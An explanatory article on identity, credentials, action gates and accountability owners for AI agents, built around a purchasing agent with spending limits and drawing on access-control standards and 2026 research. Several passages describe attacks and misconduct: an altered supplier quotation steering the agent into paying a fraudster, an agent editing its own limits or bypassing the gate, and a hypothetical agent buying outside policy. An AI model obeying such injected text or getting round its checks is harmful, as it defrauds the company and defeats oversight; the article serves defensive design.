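# Identity, credentials and accountability for AI agents, and how they work with permission checks on actions

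## What an action gate decides and what it must be told

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through software tools. It can place an order, delete a file or send a message itself, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. Some of an agent's actions are hard to undo. One safeguard is an action gate, a check between an agent and its tools that permits, defers or denies each action the agent proposes.

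A gate cannot do this alone. It must be told whose request it has received, and somebody may have to answer for an order once it has gone out. Systems for these tasks existed long before AI agents. Most belong to identity and access management, the branch of computer security that keeps track of users and their rights, and companies built them for employees and ordinary programs. How well they fit agents is still under discussion. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put that question to industry in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, with separate lists of questions on identifying agents, authenticating them, authorising them and auditing what they do.

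### One order, four questions

Suppose a company's purchasing agent acts for an employee, Alice. It may place orders of up to €2,000 each and €10,000 a month in total, and it hands payment to a second agent. The purchasing agent has already spent €7,900 this month when it proposes to buy twelve office chairs for €1,740.

The company may run the same purchasing software for Alice and for a colleague with a lower limit. Each running copy is a separate agent instance. The ordering system receives only a message over a network, so something has to work out which instance sent it, who operates that instance and for whom it acts. This is called identity resolution. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, which in this case is Alice.

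Any program can write "Alice's purchasing agent" at the top of a message, so the name alone doesn't prove who sent it. A credential is data an agent presents to prove its identity or authority, such as a signature made with a secret key that only that instance of the agent holds. Authentication means checking that proof, which ties the message to a known identity. It doesn't show that the proposed action is allowed, since an agent with a valid credential can still propose a purchase the company forbids.

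Deciding whether an action may go ahead is called authorisation, but the same word is used for granting permission in the first place, and the two are easy to confuse. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the second sense in its glossary, where it defines "authorize" as "to grant a principal access to certain information". The company did something similar weeks ago, when it set the agent's limits. On Tuesday, the gate has only to decide whether buying these chairs at this price falls within those limits.

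The grant was made by delegation, in which a principal passes some of their authority to an agent, or one agent passes some of its authority to another. Alice passes the purchasing agent part of her authority to buy for the company, and the purchasing agent then passes the payment agent authority to pay this one supplier €1,740. Authority may shrink with each delegation but never grow, a rule known as attenuation. The payment agent should therefore not receive authority over the whole monthly budget.

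Suppose the agent bought chairs when the company already had a storeroom full of them. The gate may have applied every rule correctly, but that does not settle who must answer for the purchase. Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain an action to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Software cannot carry that duty, so the agent needs an accountable owner, a named person or organisation that must answer for it. That might be Alice, the head of purchasing or the team that runs the agent.

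### The reference monitor

The idea of a check that no program can avoid comes from military computing. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to process secret and unclassified material on the same machines, for users with different security clearances. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's conclusion that no commercial system could do this safely. The panel worried more about a legitimate user who wrote hostile programs than about outsiders.

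Its answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what the user behind that program may do. The list works like a table, with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, credits the concept to earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning, and explains the three conditions that a working version has to meet:

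- nobody can tamper with it;
- it runs on every access, including those the operating system makes;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

These conditions ruled out real products. On the Honeywell 635 computer, hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the operating system, GCOS III, mostly ran with that check switched off, even while it was reading or writing data for a user. The check therefore did not cover every access. One could call the whole operating system the monitor instead, but with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, and nobody could verify that many. Nor could attack teams fill the gap. Anderson pointed out that a team that fails to break in has shown only that the state of the system's security is unknown. (No known team had failed.)

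The conditions apply to the purchasing agent with little change. If the agent knows the company's card number and can type it into a supplier's website, some purchases never reach the gate. If it can edit the file that holds its spending limits, it can tamper with the gate. And if the gate uses a second AI model to check whether an order seems reasonable, the gate probably can't be tested completely.

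Anderson's 1972 monitor relied on other systems to establish who was asking and what they were allowed to do. The concept depends on "positive identification (authentication) of all users at all times", but he placed that task outside the monitor, along with physical security and the protection of communications. The rights on the list also come from what he called an external authority.

### Deciding and enforcing

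Later designs divided the check into two parts, a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point. These are the usual names, and they appear in OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard language for writing access rules. The decision point evaluates the rules and returns an answer. The enforcement point requests that answer and carries it out. An older ISO standard calls them the access decision function and the access enforcement function. OASIS's draft *XACML v4.0* keeps the division.

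XACML also names three supporting parts: a context handler, policy information points and a policy administration point. In the chair order, the company's ordering tool is the enforcement point, which receives and holds the order. The context handler restates the order in a standard form and collects missing facts from policy information points, such as the staff directory and the accounts ledger. The decision point then applies the spending limits, which the finance department wrote at the policy administration point. Its answer goes back to the ordering tool, which sends the order to the supplier or refuses it. The answer can also carry an obligation, an extra task for the enforcement point, such as sending Alice a receipt.

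With this arrangement, the finance department can change a limit in one place for every tool the company uses. It also adds a way to fail, because a correct decision has no effect if the tool ignores it.

An XACML decision point returns one of four answers: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. NotApplicable means that no rule covers the request, and Indeterminate means that the evaluation could not finish, perhaps because the ledger was offline. A deny-biased enforcement point treats both as Deny, while a permit-biased one treats both as Permit. Only a deny-biased enforcement point is sensible for an agent that spends money.

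Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, extended this thinking to whole company networks. "Zero trust" means that a request isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the company. They treat authentication and authorisation as "discrete functions", and they count applications and other non-human entities among the subjects that make requests, so an AI agent fits their scheme without special provision. At their decision point, a policy engine makes the decision and a policy administrator passes it on. According to CyberDefenders' glossary entry *Zero Trust Architecture*, these parts communicate over a control channel separate from the application's own traffic.

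NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide to building zero trust systems, lists the facts used in an access decision, including the requester's identity and role, the health and credentials of the device, the sensitivity of the resource, the user's location and whether the user's behaviour is consistent. The decision point uses all of these facts but has to get them from somewhere else.

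Rose and colleagues place both functions before a session opens, whereas an action gate makes a fresh decision on each action. This difference matters for agents because a session can be long. An agent that logs in at nine o'clock might place forty orders by noon, and the gate would decide on each order separately.

### The decision function in Faramesh

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) formally describes a gate of this kind. Faramesh is Fatmi's own software, so this is its designer's account of what the gate should do. The software takes the agent's proposal, *I*, which may be a sentence, a tool call or a message to another program, and converts it into a standardised action, *A*. In Fatmi's example, a sentence asking to deploy a payments service to production and two differently worded tool calls all become the same record. Without this step, an agent could get a different answer by rewording the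 same request.

The gate then computes

B(*A*, *P*, *S*) → {PERMIT, DEFER, DENY}

where *P* is the set of policies in force and *S* is the state of the system at that moment. The action goes ahead if, and only if, the result is PERMIT. Some policies depend on the action alone, such as the limit of €2,000 per order. Others also need the state, such as the limit of €10,000 a month.

For an order of *a* euros, with *s* euros already spent this month, the purchasing agent's policy comes to this:

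PERMIT if *a* ≤ 2,000 and *s* + *a* ≤ 10,000

The chairs cost €1,740 and the agent has spent €7,900. The order would bring the total to €9,640, so both conditions hold and the gate returns PERMIT. If the agent had already spent €8,900, the same order would bring the total to €10,640 and fail the second condition. The finance department chooses in advance whether such an order gets DENY, which is final, or DEFER, which suspends it until something changes.

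People enter the process through DEFER. Suppose a finance manager approves the more expensive month. In Fatmi's design, the approval becomes part of *S*, and the gate evaluates the order again instead of releasing it directly. The policy must therefore contain a rule that accepts such approvals, or the gate will return DEFER again. This way, every action passes through the same function, with or without a human decision. If the gate crashes or cannot find the policy, no action goes ahead.

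The function is also deterministic, so the same *A*, *P* and *S* always give the same answer. This is useful for testing and for later inquiries, but it does not protect against errors in the policy. If someone types €20,000 into the policy instead of €2,000, the gate will consistently permit oversized orders. Fatmi lists the correctness of policies among the things the design does not guarantee.

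Fatmi argues that identity systems can only settle who may act, never whether a particular action should happen. This is fair for a simple list of users and permissions, but less so for XACML, whose rules can already refer to the action, the resource and the surrounding circumstances. Compared with XACML, Faramesh adds strict standardisation of the action and a DEFER outcome, which means "wait" and has no equivalent among XACML's four answers.

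### Where the actor comes from

The standardised action has seven fields. With the chair order filled in, they look like this:

| Field | What it holds | The chair order |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The identity on whose behalf the action runs | The purchasing agent, for Alice |
| Target | The system or domain affected | The supplier's ordering system |
| Operation | A verb from a fixed vocabulary | Purchase |
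| Resource | The particular object | Twelve office chairs |
| Parameters | The details, in a fixed format | €1,740, delivery to head office |
| Blast radius | A class for how far the effects reach | One order, one budget |
| Context | Relevant circumstances | Live system, not a test |

Software can work out most of this from the proposal, but not the actor, because an impostor would write the purchasing agent's name. In Fatmi's design, the software sets the actor field when it builds the record, using agent identities and delegated credentials from other systems. Those systems are "upstream signal providers" and take no direct part in the decision. In Fatmi's sample request, the actor is a piece of text, like the operation and the resource.

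The gate accepts the actor's name without checking it. If a stolen credential or a faulty lookup supplies the wrong name, the gate returns the same PERMIT it would return for the agent with that name, and the spending-limit calculations would not reveal the mistake.

Fatmi defines the actor field as the identity on whose behalf the action runs, which would be Alice, but also has the agent's own identity feed into it. A builder needs both identities in the record. If it names only Alice, the gate cannot distinguish her own orders from her agent's, so it cannot correctly apply the €2,000 limit, which covers only the agent. The gate also cannot apply a rule about Alice, such as one that ends her authority when she leaves the company, if the record names only the agent. Fatmi's worked example follows an email through the system, but the email's record has no actor.

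Other facts raise the same problem. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a gate that accepts facts only with a signature from an independent source. The paper names the reference monitor and XACML as forerunners. The agent first declares the action it intends to take and receives a random identifier. It then collects attestations, which are statements signed by third parties that a fact is true. Each attestation carries that identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse it for a different action. The gate checks the signatures and applies its policy. For the chairs, the ledger might sign a statement of the month's spending, and a supplier register might sign a statement that the seller is approved.

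This makes forgery much harder for the agent because it does not hold the sources' keys. But as Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, the gate can verify only that a source signed a statement, not that the statement is correct. It also cannot check whether the declared action is what the human principal wanted, since Alice, for example, may have asked for two chairs.

Existing standards have much the same boundaries. Among those that Booth and colleagues are considering for agents, SCIM covers creating, updating and removing identities, but not authentication or authorisation. SPIFFE gives running software a cryptographic identity, OpenID Connect handles authentication, and OAuth supplies the tokens that carry authorisation. No standard on their list specifies who must answer for an agent, so a company has to decide that itself, usually well before the first order and on a very different timetable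 from the gate's decisions.

| Question | What usually answers it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | A register of agents, their operators and their principals | At registration and after each change, with a lookup when a request arrives |
| What proves it? | The issuer of the credential and the system that checks it | Issued at intervals, checked at each new connection or request |
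| May this action go ahead? | The action gate | For every proposed action |
| Who answers for the result? | The accountable owner, with the help of records | Named before the agent starts work, called on when someone questions an action |

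## Why identity, credentials and reputation are usually kept outside the gate

One program could do every job in the chair order: keep the register of agents, issue their credentials, score their conduct and decide whether to allow each purchase. In most designs, the gate makes only that last decision, using facts supplied by other systems. There are good reasons for this, but several of them support a narrower conclusion than that each job needs its own system. One school of computer security would instead put the authority inside the credential.

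### A gate that looks nothing up

People can test a gate thoroughly if it only applies rules to facts that it receives. Cedar, an open-source language for access rules developed at Amazon Web Services, is an example. Its policies cannot change anything outside themselves and have no general loops, so every evaluation ends, and the same request, data and policies always give the same answer. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (*Cedar*, 2024) modelled the language in Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and proved important properties of its design. They also built a tool that turns policies into logical formulas and searches for a request on which two versions disagree. In their example, a developer rewrites the rules that stop interns from creating task lists, and the tool finds that the new version also stops interns from seeing the lists they own.

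A policy that queried the staff directory during evaluation would lose these properties, because the directory might be offline or might return different data a minute later. Cedar instead relies on the application to look up the relevant data and pass it in with each request.

The same design lets an investigator replay a decision months later. In Fatmi's sample trace, the gate records the action, the policy version, the answer and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the system's state. The hash can show that a saved copy of the state is genuine, but nobody can rebuild the state from it, so to replay the chair order, the company must also have kept the figure of €7,900.

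Even a small gate can contain mistakes. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, describes a gate with five checks, including one that compares each payment with a ceiling. An early version let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a value that computers use for failed arithmetic. This value never counts as greater than the ceiling, so the check did not block the payment. Testing with 48 disguised or malformed requests exposed the error, which would have been harder to find in a program that also managed accounts and passwords.

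### Different lifetimes, many gates

Alice's purchasing agent may stay in the company's register for as long as she has her job, and its credential might last an hour, but the gate makes each decision in milliseconds. On a single workstation, Fatmi measured a median of 2.2 milliseconds, with 95% of decisions finished within 9.6 milliseconds. Those times cover standardising the action, applying the policy and recording the result, but no call to a directory or a credential issuer. One slow reply over a network could take longer than the whole decision.

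Jobs done at such different rates need different safeguards. A person can review each new entry in the register but not each decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, favours combining a stable identity record with narrow authority that expires quickly.

The agent also goes through more than one gate, since it reads Alice's email and saves invoices to a shared drive, and each system has its own rules. OASIS's XACML 4.0 draft describes large companies where the IT, personnel, legal and finance departments each manage part of the security policy, and where staff configure every enforcement point separately. This makes changing the policy expensive and unreliable. If every gate also kept its own list of agents, someone would have to find and edit all the lists on the day Alice left. This is a strong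 argument for one shared register, though a single service could still both hold the register and make the decisions.

### Separation of duty

Accounts departments have long divided the work of making payments between people. A clerk may prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, but may not issue a cheque for a voucher they prepared. Clark and Wilson formalised this principle, separation of duty, for computer systems in 1987. Salfeld-Nebgen applies it to agents, so that whoever decides on an action weighs the evidence but does not produce it.

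In the purchasing example, an administrator who controls both the register and the gate could invent an agent, give it a high spending limit and order whatever they liked. If one team vouches for agents and another writes the spending rules, the same fraud would need two people.

Protection depends much more on who holds the keys and administrator accounts than on the number of programs. Two systems give no protection if the same administrator controls both, while a single product with two properly divided sets of administrators may give plenty.

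Separation of duty also depends on identity data. An XACML policy can require approval from more than one person, each acting in a different capacity. Suppose Alice requests an unusually large order and her own purchasing agent approves it. A gate that counts them as two independent parties would accept the approval, so it needs data showing that the agent acts for Alice.

### Scores that change

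Reputation is harder to handle than identity because it changes with each new action the agent takes. Suppose the gate requires a score of at least 0.7, and the purchasing agent's score is 0.82 on Tuesday and 0.61 on Friday. An investigator who replays Tuesday's order needs a record of the 0.82, because replaying it with Friday's score will give DENY for a purchase that the gate permitted.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) keeps a trust score inside its authorisation system and writes it into every signed permission the system issues, so anyone who later examines a permission can see the score that applied. This is a reason to record the score, but it leaves open which system should calculate it.

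A drawback of this arrangement is that the gate's refusals affect its later decisions. By default an agent starts with a score of 0.8, which falls to 0.56 after one refusal, and the sample banking policy requires at least 0.8 for a payment. If the finance department mistyped a rule and the gate wrongly refused the chair purchase, the agent would be unable to pay anyone for a time. An outside scoring service that counted refusals could cause the same problem, but a second team could at least question the score.

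### Whether an identity system can supply the gate

Fatmi goes further than recommending separation and argues that the gate "cannot be derived from IAM" (identity and access management). In Fatmi's account, an identity system evaluates a user, a role and a policy, and once it has issued a credential, the user's actions go ahead without further checks.

This is true of many real systems. An OAuth token carries scopes, which are labels for what its holder may do. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope for sending email doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose, so a service that checks only the scope will accept any message. Mellafe Zuvic found a similar gap in the public code of three sets of tools for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the toolkit from Stripe, a payment company. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use,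 but by default none of them checks whether the amount or account in a request is allowed.

Fatmi's description fits systems that judge each request on its attributes much less well. Fatmi writes that Cedar decides over static users, actions and resources. But a Cedar request also carries a context record, which can hold the time, the amount or anything else the application supplies, and Cedar policies can do simple arithmetic. Both of the purchasing agent's limits fit into one rule:

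```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"alice-purchasing",
  action == Action::"purchase",
  resource
) when {
  context.amount <= 2000 &&
  context.spent + context.amount <= 10000
};
```

Given an amount of 1,740 and earlier spending of 7,900, Cedar permits the chair purchase, just as Fatmi's function does. Standardising the request isn't new either, as OASIS had assigned this to XACML's context handler by 2013. But the context handler standardises only the format and does not guarantee that "release" and "deploy" will be treated as the same action, which Fatmi's design requires.

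Identity specialists are also building gates. The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) announced a finished standard from AuthZEN, the foundation's authorisation working group, that lets software query a policy decision point. In June the OpenID Foundation (2026) adopted two further drafts, one for individual tool calls by agents and one for actions that a policy cannot authorise yet because something is missing, such as an approval. The second is close to Fatmi's DEFER.

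Fatmi's claim is partly right. Cedar returns a decision, but the language does not force an application to request one or obey it. In Faramesh, the component that carries out actions rejects any action without a signed decision tied to it, and all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed. But a company could build the same protection around Cedar. Salfeld-Nebgen's gate uses Cedar policies, and the agent in that design cannot carry out the controlled actions by itself.

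Fatmi responds to such examples by saying that an identity system that does this has brought in the same boundary "under a different name". On that reading, no example could count against the claim, because any identity system that contains a gate has just added one. Still, a company that buys identity software should check whether the software examines each action, since many products stop at the login or the token.

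### One shared layer

Okta, which sells identity software, argues against using a patchwork of tools. A token store lacks information about the chain of delegation, and a network gateway lacks a record of what the human originally asked for. Okta's example is the Salesloft Drift breach, in which OAuth tokens stayed active for months after the work they served had ended, and attackers reached more than 700 organisations. Okta attributes this to systems checking authorisation only once, when they issued the tokens. It wants one layer of identity and authorisation beneath every tool.

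The breach is good evidence that when a job finishes or an employee leaves, every system that relies on that information has to be updated, but it is weaker evidence for a single layer. Okta itself offers a directory, a token store, a service that checks permissions at the moment of action and a governance tool, which are much the same separate functions with shared data. Okta also says its products could have helped in each incident it describes, but it reports no test of whether they would have.

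The head of Permit.io, which sells authorisation software, makes the opposite commercial argument. *Agent Identity Is Not Agent Authorization* grants that Microsoft's Entra Agent ID registers agents, controls their access to tokens and logs their sign-ins, but points out that it does not allow or deny individual tool calls, and recommends a separate gate for that. The gate would need data on who the agent is, who delegated the task, whether that delegation still stands, and what the task was. Most of this has to come from identity systems. The two companies therefore agree fairly closely on which facts the decision requires, though each recommends buying the part it sells.

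The boundary between issuing credentials and judging actions may blur further. Many OAuth specifications include a step where a server decides whether to issue a token, and all of them leave that decision to local policy. *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance* (Gazitt, 2026) proposes sending the decision to a policy decision point through the OpenID Foundation's standard. The same engine could then approve the purchasing agent's credential and later approve its purchase of the chairs, using different rules for each.

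### The confused deputy

A more basic objection, from capability security, is that the trouble starts when a system checks who is asking and then lets that party use whatever authority it has. The standard example is an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s, which Hardy (1988) describes in *The Confused Deputy*.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler had permission to write files in SYSX so that it could save statistics on its own use. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

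Every check gave the right result. The compiler was correctly identified and had permission to write in that directory. But it held authority from both the user and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare tried adding a command for switching between the two, but soon found programs that needed more than two.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy as a situation in which a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, and the deputy exercises it because of a request from the user.

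The purchasing agent can end up in the same position. Suppose a fraudster alters the furniture supplier's quotation to request payment to a new bank account. The purchasing agent reads it and tells the payment agent to send €1,740 to that account. The fraudster has no right to spend the company's money, but the agents do, and they spend it because of what the fraudster wrote. The gate finds a genuine agent, a valid credential, an amount under €2,000 and a monthly total of €9,640, and returns PERMIT. A stricter identity check would not stop the payment, because nobody lied about who they were.

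AI agents are especially exposed to this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

### Authority inside the credential

Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a thing and gives its holder the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each user would give it another for the debugging output. The compiler would never use its own authority to open a file that a user named, so typing the billing file's name would not give a user access to it.

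For the chairs, the finance department could create a capability to pay up to €1,740 into the supplier's registered account. The purchasing agent would pass it to the payment agent, which would have no other power to pay and so could not send money to the account in the altered quotation. This works as long as the purchasing agent cannot create such capabilities for accounts it chooses. Otherwise, the fraudster could try to trick it into creating one for the fraudster's account.

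An ordinary gate can also stop this fraud if it has a rule about the payee. In Mellafe Zuvic's test, LangChain's normal process carried out a fixed request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, while a gate with a list of approved accounts refused it. Hardy had rejected a similar repair because the compiler had good reasons to write to files all over the system, and nobody could keep a complete list of the dangerous ones. Payments are easier because a company knows its suppliers and can refuse everyone else. An agent that edits documents across the whole company is closer to Hardy's compiler, and capabilities are more useful there.

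Suresh and Gao combine the two approaches in the clearest departure from strict separation. The system that applies the policy also issues the credential, a signed permission for one agent, action, resource and declared purpose. Their sample payment permission lasts 30 seconds and works once. A gateway checks it before the tool runs. Since that permission covers transfers in general, an attacker could still manipulate the choice of recipient, so the system also checks where the recipient's details came from and refuses any that appear only in untrusted text. With GPT-5.4, none of the roughly 2,000 attacks in two standard test sets succeeded. Across all their tests, agents under attack completed nearly as many of their proper tasks with the protection as without it. The researchers wrote policies to suit the tools in those tests, so a company with untidier tools and documents would probably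 have to do much of that work itself.

If the purchasing agent holds valid capabilities for forty suppliers, a misleading document might still persuade it to use the wrong one. According to *Proof-of-Continuity*, this is because holding a token is enough to use it, and nothing in the token ties each use to the request that led to it.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an agent to the authority shared by everyone in its chain of delegation. This would help if a colleague with no purchasing rights asked Alice's agent for a laptop and the system recorded the colleague as part of the chain. It would not help with the altered quotation, because the fraudster never joins the chain and everyone in it is allowed to spend €1,740. To distinguish the two cases, Surapani and colleagues keep one map of who passed authority to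 whom and another of where information came from, and they want the gate to consult both before each action.

### What separation costs

Facts can go out of date before they reach the gate. Mukhija and Gupta (2026), in *Beyond Human Identity*, imagine a procurement agent whose request is legitimate at 9:00. By 11:30 the company has cancelled the project, but the approval is still technically valid. The expiry times on Salfeld-Nebgen's attestations shorten the period in which outdated facts can be accepted, but facts can still change before an attestation expires. For long tasks, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that withdrawing a permission has to interrupt agents already at work, because a check at the start can't detect a later withdrawal.

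Suppose Alice resigns at ten o'clock and the personnel department updates the register at once. If the gate checks only the agent's credential, which expires at eleven, the agent can keep placing orders for another hour. With €7,900 already spent, the monthly limit would cap the loss at €2,100 if the ledger was up to date. Merging the systems would shorten the delay, but someone would still have to report that Alice had left.

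The register may list the agent under one name, its credential may carry a number, and the ledger may record spending by agent instance, so the records can fail to match. Suppose the software restarts overnight and the new instance gets a new number. The ledger shows no spending under that number, so the agent has another €10,000 to spend in the same month, even though no component has failed and no one has attacked the system. The problem is worse between companies, because one firm's description of a task has to be translated into permissions that another firm's systems can use.

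Sometimes no team is responsible for a job. Mukhija and Gupta cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 51% of organisations reported no clear ownership of their AI identities and 16% did not track the creation of new AI credentials. The survey doesn't show that separating the systems caused this, since a company can also neglect a single system. But separation does create particular gaps. For example, the identity team might retire the purchasing agent without knowing that it had passed authority to the payment agent, which would keep running with a working credential. To prevent this, the company needs a record of every grant an agent has passed on, and one team responsible for withdrawing those grants.

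## Registering an agent and establishing which one is acting

Before a company can register its agents, it has to decide what counts as one agent. In the earlier example, an overnight restart gave the purchasing agent a second €10,000 to spend because the ledger kept a separate total for each running copy of the software. The finance department had meant the limit to cover everything the software buys for Alice, however often it restarts.

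### What to identify

A record of the chair order could name at least eight different things.

| Level | In the chair order | What it helps to answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI model that chooses the actions | Could a known fault in this model explain a bad order? |
| Version | One release of that model | Do earlier tests still apply? |
| Product | The purchasing software | Who can repair a defect, and who else has it? |
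| Deployment | The software as set up for Alice, with its prompt and tools | Which spending limits apply? |
| Instance | The copy running on Tuesday | Which copy should someone stop? |
| Session | The run of work that began when Alice asked for chairs | What led to this order? |
| Operator | The team that runs the software | Whom should a supplier call? |
| Principal | Alice | Whose authority did the agent use? |

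The right level of identification depends on why someone needs it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, lists several reasons, including working out who is responsible for a mistake, serving agents more efficiently and blocking malicious requests. Each needs different information, and some may not require identifying the agent at all. Flanagan also reports that standards engineers at IETF 127 discussed how OAuth client identifiers have never clearly distinguished a piece of software from a running instance of it.

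Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, give a formal definition that helps here. Write val(*i*, *x*) for the value of attribute *i* for agent *x*. The attribute is an identifier if every agent in the system has a value for it and

val(*i*, *x*₁) ≠ val(*i*, *x*₂) whenever *x*₁ and *x*₂ are different agents.

Identity resolution does the reverse. It takes a value and returns the one agent that has it, or nothing if no agent does. A hash of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) isn't enough for this, because two agents built from the same release have the same hash. Ramil and colleagues call such an attribute a partial identifier, since it narrows the search but doesn't single out one agent.

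The company has to decide what *x* stands for, because the definition leaves it open. If *x* is an instance, the restarted purchasing agent is a new agent with no spending history, whereas if *x* is a deployment, it is the same agent and has already spent €7,900. The sensible arrangement is to attach the spending limits to the deployment and give each instance its own number, linked to that deployment. The ledger can then add up spending correctly, and an administrator can still stop one faulty instance.

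### A registry entry

A company adds employees to its records when it hires them and removes them when they resign. Software has no equivalent of hiring or resignation, and a developer can start an agent in an afternoon without telling anyone. Virtualization Review's *Amid Rise of AI Agents, Advice for Dealing with 'Non-Human Identities'* (2026) describes a report in which the Cloud Security Alliance argues that, for this reason, software identities need their own system of governance. The problem predates AI agents, and the report also covers service accounts, devices and other programs.

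A service account is a login made for a program instead of a person. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a team in a hurry that lets its new procurement agent use an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has bought items outside company policy, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The agent has no named sponsor, and the evidence is scattered across chat records and tool logs. When several programs share an account, the log shows only the account, so nobody can tell which program placed an order.

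ABT Labs, a website with guidance on governing agents, proposes an entry with a unique identifier, a named owner, an accountable executive, an operating mode, a risk tier, the permitted systems and actions, and a status. For Alice's purchasing agent, a fuller entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | PA-0417, never reused |
| Purpose | Buy the office furniture and supplies that Alice requests |
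| Principal | Alice |
| Accountable owner | Bruno, head of purchasing |
| Operator | Purchasing systems team, with an emergency contact |
| Model and configuration | Exact model version, with hashes of the prompt and settings |
| Tools | Ordering system; Alice's mailbox (read only); invoice folder |
| May delegate to | The payment agent, one payment at a time |
| Limits | Link to the finance department's rule (€2,000 an order, €10,000 a month) |
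| Running instances | Updated automatically as copies start and stop |
| Status | Active |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if Alice leaves or changes jobs |

The entry links to the limits instead of copying them, because a copy would sooner or later differ from the gate's policy. Bruno is the accountable owner because he can change the agent's job or shut it down, which Alice may not be able to do. His name is only useful while he is on staff, so the register should take owners' names from the staff directory and alert someone when an owner leaves. An agent stops on its expiry date unless somebody renews its entry, so forgotten agents don't keep running.

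ABT Labs also refuses to issue credentials to any agent without an entry in the register. This gives developers a reason to register their agents, but it only works for credentials that the company issues to agents. If Alice types her own password into an assistant she found online, the ordering system identifies the assistant as Alice without checking the register.

Large organisations are still some way from a complete register of agents. The US intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in August that the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). NIST hasn't settled what a register entry should contain. Booth and colleagues asked industry what metadata is essential for an agent, and their paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards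 for Agent Identity*, 2026). NIST has followed it with a series of posts, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In another post, which draws on the public comments, NIST warns companies not to return to outdated security practices in the rush to use agents, and notes that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades.

### From running software to an identity document

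The entry for PA-0417 describes an agent, but the ordering system must verify that the program sending it a message is that agent. The company could give the program a password, but would have to store it in a file the program can read, and anyone who copied that file could pose as the agent.

Workload attestation avoids the stored password. A workload is any running piece of software, and the system identifies it by inspecting it from outside, much as a guard might recognise an employee by sight. SPIFFE is the most widely used standard for the resulting identities, and SPIRE is the open-source software that usually issues them. SPIRE has a central server and a small helper program on each machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an "agent", which has nothing to do with AI.) The process goes like this:

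1. An administrator records a name for the workload on the server, along with the conditions that a program must meet to receive it. For the purchasing agent, the conditions might be a particular operating-system account and a particular software package.
2. When a machine starts, its helper proves to the server which machine it is. The evidence might be a document signed by the cloud provider or a key held in a security chip.
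3. The purchasing agent starts and asks the helper for an identity over a connection that exists only inside the machine. It presents no password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which program is at the other end of the connection, which account it runs under and which package it came from.
5. If the answers meet the recorded conditions, the server signs a short-lived identity document that contains the workload's name. The document goes to the agent with a matching secret key.
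6. The agent presents the document to the ordering system and proves that it holds the key. The ordering system checks the server's signature, and the helper fetches a new document before the old one expires, often within an hour.

The agent never describes itself, so it can't simply claim another agent's name. The company has to trust the server, the helper and the operating system instead. An attacker who controls the whole machine can give the helper false answers.

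If Alice's agent and her colleague's run from the same package under the same account, both meet the same conditions and receive the same name, so the gate can't apply their different limits. The company could separate them by running each under its own account. Even then, two copies of Alice's agent would normally share a name, so the instance number has to come from another source.

Ramil and colleagues point out that SPIFFE establishes which machine or container is running, but not which model weights are in use or whether the agent behaves as expected. The point about weights is slightly too harsh, because SPIRE can check the hash of a software package, and if the package contains the weights, changing them would change the hash. But many agents send their requests to a model on another company's servers, so the package and the agent's identity stay the same when the model changes. The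 agent's identity document would also remain valid while the agent followed instructions hidden in an altered quotation.

### When the agent changes

Suppose the purchasing systems team moves the agent to a cheaper model on Wednesday. Its name, owner and credential stay the same, but Bruno approved it based on tests of the old model. Editing the prompt can have as large an effect. If someone deletes the sentence that tells the agent to compare three suppliers, it may start buying from the first one it finds, even though a hash of the model's weights would not change. A company should therefore treat either change as a new version of the same deployment, review the new version, and carry over the spending total.

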